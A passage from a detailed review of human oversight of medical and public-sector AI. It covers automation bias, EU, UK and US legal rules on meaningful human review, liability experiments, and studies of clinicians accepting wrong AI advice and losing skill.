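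Proving automation bias also requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In their example, the provider of a recruitment system promises that it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule, but the human reviewer thinks the process was fair and approves the list. If someone later accuses her of automation bias, a court can't decide whether she was wrong simply by applying the 80% figure, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics.

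Laux and Ruschemeier would like the harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement by experiment could be the "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost. When they wrote, the standards bodies had not published any measures for raising awareness.

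### When a decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can avoid the Article by having a human take part, so it matters how much the human has to do.

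In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. If a caseworker confirms two hundred benefit refusals with one click, those decisions still fall under Article 22, whatever her job title.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score, and SCHUFA replied in effect that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every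 time.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision counts as automated if it rested decisively on an automated one, even if the person responsible had the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that complying with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act doesn't guarantee that a decision falls outside Article 22. If a bank's loan officers practically always followed the score, its refusals might still be automated in law, even if the bank had trained the officers, warned them about automation bias and let them overrule the score.

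A high rate of agreement with the software isn't enough to make a decision automated, because a radiologist who examines every box on its merits will also agree with good software nearly all the time. The Court considered a lender that relied heavily on a single number, and it is less clear how the ruling applies to a reviewer who has her own evidence. Because the agreement rate can't distinguish these two situations, a record of what the reviewer looked at would help to tell them apart.

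In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a non-binding paper on human oversight of automated decision-making. The Supervisor says many common assumptions about how well people monitor such systems are too optimistic, and warns that token oversight can create a false sense of security.

Human review is meant to protect patients, but it may also weaken their claim to an explanation. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software puts the chance that a lung nodule is malignant at 87%, and a patient who asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. Under the GDPR, a patient subject to a solely automated decision can claim meaningful information about the logic behind it, but most clinical AI doesn't meet that threshold because a clinician formally decides.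 Ankolekar looks to the AI Act for another legal basis. However, the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions based on Annex III systems, and most diagnostic software is classified as high-risk under a different provision.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also lets organisations take significant automated decisions more freely than before, provided that they tell the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so in medicine the lawfulness of a decision can still depend on whether the human involvement was meaningful.

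The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had explained the idea in its guidance on AI and data protection before the Act passed. Under the guidance, reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, weigh it with other factors, and be able to go against it. The ICO names automation bias and lack of interpretability as two reasons a review might not be meaningful. The guidance comes closer to an informed sign-off than anything in Article 14(4), because it describes what the reviewer does as well as what she is able to do.

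### The FDA's test of whether a clinician can review the advice

In the United States, the comparable test helps determine whether the FDA regulates a piece of software at all. Congress excluded decision-support software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about the patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines, and it must support a professional's judgement without directing it. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

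The radiologist's software and the endocrinologist's thyroid tool both analyse images, so they are devices even if their advice is easy to check. The fourth criterion matters for software that reads records.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how a developer can meet this requirement. The software or its labelling should state the intended user and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm. This description should let the clinician judge whether the test patients resemble her own. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods that achieve the same thing.

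One of its examples is close to the radiologist's work. A program reads a woman's medical record, including the findings of her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and clearly describes its purpose and intended users, and the decision isn't urgent. The program still fails the fourth criterion, which a large dataset and a respectable accuracy figure aren't enough to meet. The clinician can't tell which information the program took from the record or which variables mattered most to the recommendation. She also has no details about the test data, such as the mix of breast densities, so she can't judge whether the results apply to her patient.

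FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users lack the time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, however well the developer documents it. This is one reason an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device. FDA regulates a program that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours, but may not regulate one that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease.

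FDA is more permissive about single recommendations. In principle, software that gives one answer instead of a list of options fails the third criterion, because it directs the clinician's judgement. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples include a program that suggests one particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This makes sense where the alternatives are poor, since adding bad options to the list would help nobody. However, a clinician may then see only one answer from software that FDA hasn't checked, and she may need to question whether it was the only appropriate one.

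Software that fails the fourth criterion can still be marketed, but it counts as a device and may need FDA clearance or approval. The FDA in effect treats the clinician's ability to check the advice as a substitute for its own scrutiny. That is coherent as long as clinicians do check, but the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion, but software can meet it even if the doctors who buy it never open the explanation.

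### Insurers and the denial of care

Several US states regulate how insurers' reviewers decide whether to pay for treatment. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to decide that care is not medically necessary. The decision-maker must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An AI tool may assist, but it may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to personally review any denial on those grounds, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

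Arizona's wording is stricter about how the doctor decides, and a reported case at the insurer Cigna suggests why that matters. ProPublica's 2023 article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna disputed the account. If it is accurate, a licensed physician signed every denial, so a rule requiring only a physician's signature would not have prevented any of them.

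In June 2026, the AMA, the largest association of American doctors, adopted a policy that calls for regular audits of insurers' AI tools, including after significant changes to a model or its training data. It also asks insurers to disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision. The policy is not legally binding on insurers.

### Liability for following or rejecting the advice

When a patient sues, the court generally asks whether the clinician did what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done, and whether any failure caused the harm. AI makes the first question harder to answer because hospitals have adopted it unevenly. Sánchez describes a transitional period in which using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for disregarding available information after rejecting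 correct advice.

There is little case law so far. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises that clinicians who accept or reject AI advice should be able to give a reason other than the fact that the system produced it. Researchers have also given members of the public invented cases to test how jurors might react.

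Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. The scan and the mistake were the same each time, so the difference came from the AI's conclusion.

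When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people otherwise think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Radiologists need to know the error rate to review the AI's advice properly, and the same figure may also protect them in court.

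A follow-up by the same group tested whether the way the radiologist works makes a difference. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who found no bleed although the AI had correctly flagged the scan. In one version she read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other she read it before the AI's result arrived and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two.

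The second reading didn't help the patient in this story, so the participants were giving credit for the procedure itself. That is encouraging for anyone who wants the law to reward real review, but more than half still blamed a radiologist who had looked twice and disagreed with the software in good faith. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, the results may not carry over to real trials, and nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

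Both experiments concern missed disease. Neither covered a radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because of a software flag, a case that is less likely to reach court. A radiologist who thinks only of her own legal risk would therefore accept every flag. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says in the Penn State report that the penalty for disagreeing with AI is too high, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

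In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment, on treatment. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts usually rely on court-appointed medical experts, while in the United States a lay jury decides. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

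The table arranges the average ratings by the dose that the patient received, which makes the influence of the AI easier to see.

| Dose given | The AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
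| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed with her, for both doses. Among the German physicians, the difference was statistically significant only for the nonstandard dose, and among the German public only for the standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues also found that all three groups gave equivalent ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. They conclude that the fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from using AI that departs from standard care. However, their margin for equivalence was generous, at half a standard deviation, and the answers date from 2023 and 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

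These results are less reassuring for human review than for the adoption of AI. The AI's agreement gave the doctor some protection, but the experiment didn't vary how carefully she had considered the advice, so a doctor who accepted the dose without reading the chart would have had the same protection. If real courts behave this way, negligence law rewards doctors for agreeing with the AI, and a reviewer who does her job properly takes a legal risk each time she finds an error.

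### Who should answer for the decision

Madeleine Clare Elish calls the general problem a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. Lawton and colleagues raise the same risk in health care in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the usual arrangement can reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while the law still holds her accountable for the decision.

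In *The BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe review by a clinician as a fragile safeguard that makes her the final guarantor of the system's safety. The endocrinologist in their thyroid example didn't build the tool, yet she carries the risk of overruling it. They also point out that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software, but often don't regulate the risk scores that emergency departments develop locally or the general-purpose chatbots that family doctors use. The clinician's review may then be the only check where she has the least information about how well the system performs.

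One of two ways to respond is to narrow what the clinician has to do. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that regulators and hospitals leave much of the governance of medical AI to the individual clinician. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises proposals by the legal scholar Price, who wants regulators and hospitals to define clear, limited roles for clinicians and support them with training and monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that can work without constant supervision. Treating it as independent would be more honest where human review adds little, but it depends on testing that is good enough to replace the reviewer.

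The other is to spread the responsibility. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society for specialists in health data, does this in its *Proposed Policy Positions* by dividing human oversight into four "loops". People with relevant expertise help design the software, use it with patients, decide whether to deploy it, and monitor and update it afterwards. AMIA says that "a clinician reviews the output" works as oversight only if clinicians can understand the system and use it appropriately. At a minimum, it wants information about the training data, labelling like that on drugs, clinical validation, and explanations that have been reviewed by humans and not only by a second AI. But the same draft describes decision support that passes through a clinician as generally lower in risk. This is hard to reconcile with the warning, because the risk is lower only if the clinician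 catches errors.

There are still good reasons for a named person to sign. A harmed patient needs someone who can tell her what happened, and an organisation in which everyone shares responsibility may not provide that person. A named reviewer can also correct the record or stop a treatment the same day, while a committee might take weeks. A reviewer who expects to explain her decision also has a reason to look at the scan. AMIA keeps humans responsible too, and its diagram of the loops is titled *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*.

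The two sides are closer than they seem, because having to explain a decision is different from having to pay for it. NHS hospitals in England already largely separate the two, since the hospital trust normally pays the damages for its doctors' negligence, while each doctor still answers to her professional regulator. EU law is also moving some of the cost to manufacturers. Under a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, people can claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that the maker was negligent. So a hospital can reasonably ask the radiologist to explain why she recalled a woman, but it has a much weaker case for leaving the radiologist to pay for an error she could not have detected.

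The table sets out the main rules. Most of the proof they require is about the software or the organisation, and individual decisions are regularly examined only under negligence law.

| Rule | What the reviewer must be able to do | What proof is required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4) (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject it, and stop the system | The provider's technical documentation and instructions |
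| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) (same dates) | Use the competence, training, authority and support that the deployer has given her | Evidence from the deployer about whom it assigned; it must also keep the system's logs for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling | Change the decision after considering all the relevant data, so that the automated output is not decisive | The organisation must be able to show that it complies |
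| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | The organisation must be able to show that it complies, taking account of profiling |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Independently review the basis for a recommendation, with enough time to do so | Content of the software and its labelling; sometimes usability tests |
| California's law on insurers | Decide on medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances, as a licensed and competent professional | The insurer's written policies, and access to the tool for state inspectors |
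| Arizona's law on insurers | Review a denial personally, using independent medical judgement | Evidence that the medical director reviewed the individual denial |
| Negligence law | Act as a reasonably careful practitioner would | Usually expert evidence on the individual case, with the burden of proof generally on the patient |

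## Judging the risk that a reviewer will accept wrong advice

A hospital can comply with most of these rules without knowing how often its radiologists accept wrong advice. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, warns that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, and that they aren't always. Before a hospital relies on review, it should estimate how often the software is wrong and what share of its wrong recommendations the reviewer accepts. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases in which the reviewer accepts wrong advice. If 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong and the radiologist accepts 40% of those, the radiologist accepts wrong advice in 2% of all cases.

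Testing the software can measure its error rate. The acceptance rate is harder to measure because it depends on the reviewer, the task and the working conditions. Most evidence about it comes from experiments.

### How reviewers come to accept wrong advice

Suppose again that the software draws a box around the scar from last year's biopsy. A radiologist who opens the scan with the box already showing starts from the idea that the boxed area is suspicious and often adjusts her judgment too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

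She then studies the patch and gives the rest of the scan less attention than she would have without the box. Sánchez reports that in the breast-screening experiment, ten NHS readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The drop in a screening clinic could be quite different, because the experiment had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately chose a set of scans with many AI errors.

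The radiologist may also discount evidence that doesn't fit the advice. The shape of the patch might have reminded her of a scar on an unmarked scan, but inside a box it looks like an oddly shaped tumour. This would explain why some people in the studies that Lyell and colleagues cite called up all the evidence and still followed the wrong advice.

Checking is also more work for her than agreeing. She can accept the box with one click, but to reject it she has to open the old record, find the pathology report and compare the position of the biopsy with the position of the patch. The better the software is, the less often a check finds an error. If a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one, she spends 40 minutes for each error she finds when 5% of the boxes are wrong, and more than three hours when 1% are. A radiologist who stops checking at that point saves a lot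 of time and is nearly always right. Better software makes fewer errors, but it may also make her more likely to miss each one that remains.

This account combines findings from separate studies, and a reviewer can accept wrong advice without going through every step. A reviewer can also anchor on her own first idea and discount the AI's advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that some physicians had anchored on their own first diagnosis and dismissed correct advice. Holding firmly to a first idea protects a reviewer from bad advice, but she also loses much of the benefit of good advice.

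### The mammography experiment of 2023

The best-known measurement of this risk comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes. Dratsch's team asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

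When the advice was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, the moderately experienced 81.3%, and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The three groups were almost equal with good advice, and differences in skill appeared only when the advice was bad. A hospital that judges its radiologists when the software is working well may therefore not know which of them would notice an error.

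The experiment has serious limits as a guide to practice. The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI. Thirty per cent of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than that of any system in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. It isn't obvious which way these features distort the result. Frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, while the lack of consequences may have made them less careful. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

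The figures also compare right advice with wrong advice, rather than either with no advice, so the 60-point gap among the least experienced reviewers combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. If these reviewers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, about 20 points of the gap would come from the help and 40 from the harm.

Other studies have measured performance without AI, and they confirm that wrong advice does some harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy below the unaided level. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, also below their baseline.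 Adding explanations to the biased predictions made no statistically significant difference.

### Newer experiments, with language models

Unlike the single suggested category that radiologists see when rating a mammogram, a language model's diagnosis comes with a fluent argument, and doctors can choose whether to consult it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such advice is wrong. Their participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

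Physicians who got the error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

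The gap is much smaller than in the mammography experiment, but the scores appear to cover all six cases, and even the group given flawed advice received sound advice on three of them. The gap was probably wider on the three cases with errors. As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice made people perform worse than they would have alone or only deprived them of the help that sound advice gives.

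Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also studied breast imaging, but used written descriptions of scans. Twenty radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, assessed 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either fitted the case or was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Ten residents were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a breast radiology rotation.

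With misleading estimates, the early-stage residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 45.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when the estimates fitted the case. For cancers, their share of correct choices fell from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents chose correctly almost as often with misleading estimates (89.3%) as with fitting ones (90.7%). They also had less confidence in the misleading estimates, with a median rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents.

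Surprisingly, residents in the 2023 experiment resisted bad advice better than the very experienced radiologists did. This may be partly because the cases were described in writing, so residents didn't have to find the features on an image, which is the hard part. A resident who reads that a mass has irregular edges can see at once that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. The study had only ten residents in each group and used no real images, so it gives little reason to expect a fourth-year resident in a reading room to resist bad advice equally well.

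*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) has the most informative design. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all of whom had diseases that are hard to diagnose. In 140 of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor a changing list of possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it also listened and drew up a list, but the doctor couldn't see it.

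The hidden lists show how often doctors would have made the same mistake as the AI on their own. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. Without the hidden lists, researchers would have attributed all 29 matches to the AI, though most of them might have happened anyway.

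The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). This was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a large effect as well as with none. The mistakes that the doctor and the AI shared are easy to explain, because the AI knew only what it heard in the conversation, and the doctor chose the questions. If she never asked about a crucial symptom, neither of them learned of it. Their agreement was then much weaker evidence than it seemed, which is how false confirmation can arise.

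The assistant also helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their three answers in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. In exploratory analyses, doctors did about 44 percentage points better with the assistant on the hardest quarter of cases, but about 8 points worse on the easiest quarter. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant because doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Still, the results suggest that a hospital might get most of the benefit, and avoid some of the harm, by offering advice only on difficult cases.

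### Why the clinic may look different

A large trial with real patients contrasts with these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before a hospital appointment and sends the specialist a report with the patient's history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. It randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it.

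Tao and colleagues had planned in advance to look for signs that specialists were copying the chatbot. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling notes on PreA patients from notes on other patients. They also found no significant differences in the recorded history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

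That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. If PreA usually suggested the diagnosis that the specialist would have reached anyway, a specialist who copied it would have written much the same notes as one who ignored it. The trial did not insert any wrong advice, so it could not show how specialists respond to an error. In a separate comparison, the specialists' notes agreed with PreA's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. Open disagreement was under 6% in every area compared, and in the remaining cases the specialist had written nothing on the point. These figures don't show whether the specialists copied PreA or agreed with it independently.

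Other results strongly suggest that the reports had some influence. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each one, and their consultations were 28.7% shorter than those without PreA. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The trial is still evidence against a large, systematic shift in what specialists diagnose and order, but it doesn't show how many individual errors they would catch.

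In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists read the mammograms of 105,934 women either with AI support or by standard double reading. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Any automation bias therefore did not cause a large rise in missed cancers or needless recalls. However, the trial measured the radiologists and the software together, so good software could have produced these results even if the radiologists checked its advice carelessly.

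Laboratory and clinical results may differ for several reasons. Experimenters include many errors so that they can measure how participants respond, while a radiologist at work may go for days without encountering one. She also has more information, such as old scans and input from colleagues and the patient, but more interruptions. An experimenter knows at once when a participant has accepted wrong advice, but a hospital may find out years later or never, so a lack of reported harm in the clinic is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials large enough to detect benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm.

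Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. A specialist might ignore PreA's diagnosis but learn from its report that the patient has stopped taking a drug. An experiment that records only whether she accepted the diagnosis would miss this benefit. That is a good reason to measure more than acceptance, but a hospital that wants its reviewers to catch errors still needs to know how many they accept.

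### What raises or lowers the risk

Of the factors that might protect a reviewer from accepting wrong advice, experience has the most consistent support. Less experienced participants did worse with wrong advice in both breast-imaging experiments, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which juniors and non-specialists agreed with wrong output more often. But the protection is only partial. The most experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice, and the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also point out that a senior clinician may reject bad advice simply because she is confident in herself, in which case she will reject good advice too.

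The difficulty of checking advice is probably just as important, but the evidence is less direct. Liu and colleagues cite work in which people deferred more to an AI system as its output became harder to verify. Sánchez uses the same idea to explain why AI helped in mammography and colonoscopy but not in the trial of open-ended diagnosis with GPT-4. A radiologist can check a box by looking inside it, while a physician needs almost as much reasoning to check a diagnosis as to reach one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it fits the written breast cases, where anyone who had learned the terms could easily check the advice.

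Many writers say time pressure makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong advice, and the FDA's rules take it into account, but few writers measure its effect. AuntMinnieEurope quotes an editorial in which Khera and colleagues give their opinion that time pressure is likely to worsen errors from automation bias. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) cites reviews from 2025 that found more automation bias in decisions made under time pressure. In the Madrid study, the assistant seemed to improve accuracy less when a doctor had been busy for the previous two hours, but that pattern could easily be due to chance. Time pressure very likely matters, because checking advice takes time, but these sources don't show how many more errors a reviewer accepts for each minute lost.

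The system's earlier accuracy should also raise the risk, for the reason the two-minute check illustrates. Dratsch and colleagues evidently expected this when they began with ten correct suggestions. But every radiologist saw those ten, so we can't tell how much they contributed to later errors. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, which suggests that a reviewer can stop checking a system without having great faith in it.

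Training in AI has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still followed flawed advice, though the trial included no untrained physicians, so they might have done even worse without the course. Clinical training has better support. The advanced residents resisted bad estimates, but they differed from their juniors in years of practice as well as in the rotation they had completed. Information about the particular case may help where general warnings don't. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, those who saw accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

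Whether the advice comes from a machine or a person may matter little. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaced the software with a confident colleague might therefore have much the same problem.

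### Public officials and advice that fits a stereotype

Research on government decisions supports this conclusion and identifies a risk that an average acceptance rate would hide. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. For example, a caseworker might question a fraud warning about an applicant with a local name but accept the same warning about an applicant with a foreign name.

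In the first of three experiments in the Netherlands, 605 participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also found selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The 1,345 participants in the third experiment were all civil servants. Again, participants did not favour the algorithm over the expert, but this time they showed no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants wary. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm with discriminatory results. This explanation is plausible but untested. Civil servants may also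 differ from the earlier participants in other ways, or may take more care to appear fair when researchers are watching.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias, but they were testing whether people prefer advice from a machine. Someone who accepts wrong advice equally often from an algorithm and an expert shows no such preference, but may still be failing to check the advice. The evidence for selective adherence is mixed, with one positive result and one negative, but the possible harm is serious enough to look for. Suppose a caseworker catches 80% of the wrong fraud warnings about one group and 20% of an equal number about another. She catches half overall, but four-fifths of the wrong warnings she misses are about families in the second group.

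### Loss of skill from routine use

Even a good estimate of the acceptance rate may go out of date, because using the software can change the reviewer. A radiologist who gets used to letting the boxes guide her eyes may become worse at finding tumours without them, a skill she needs when the software misses one. Researchers call the loss of an established skill deskilling.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose work Sánchez reviews, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations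 before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after.

That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, and it remained after statistical adjustment for other factors. But the examinations weren't randomly assigned, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed. Van Zyl treats the result as a clear demonstration that continuous AI support can depress unaided performance. Sánchez's more cautious reading suits the design better. He calls the result an early signal, which doesn't show that the loss lasts or occurs in other specialties.

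Sánchez, who last searched the literature in August 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. He selected his sources by judgement and didn't aim to be exhaustive, so he may have left out a replication. Van Zyl also cites a 2025 study of 666 members of the public in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. That study can't show whether the tools weakened their thinking or whether people who think less critically use the tools more.

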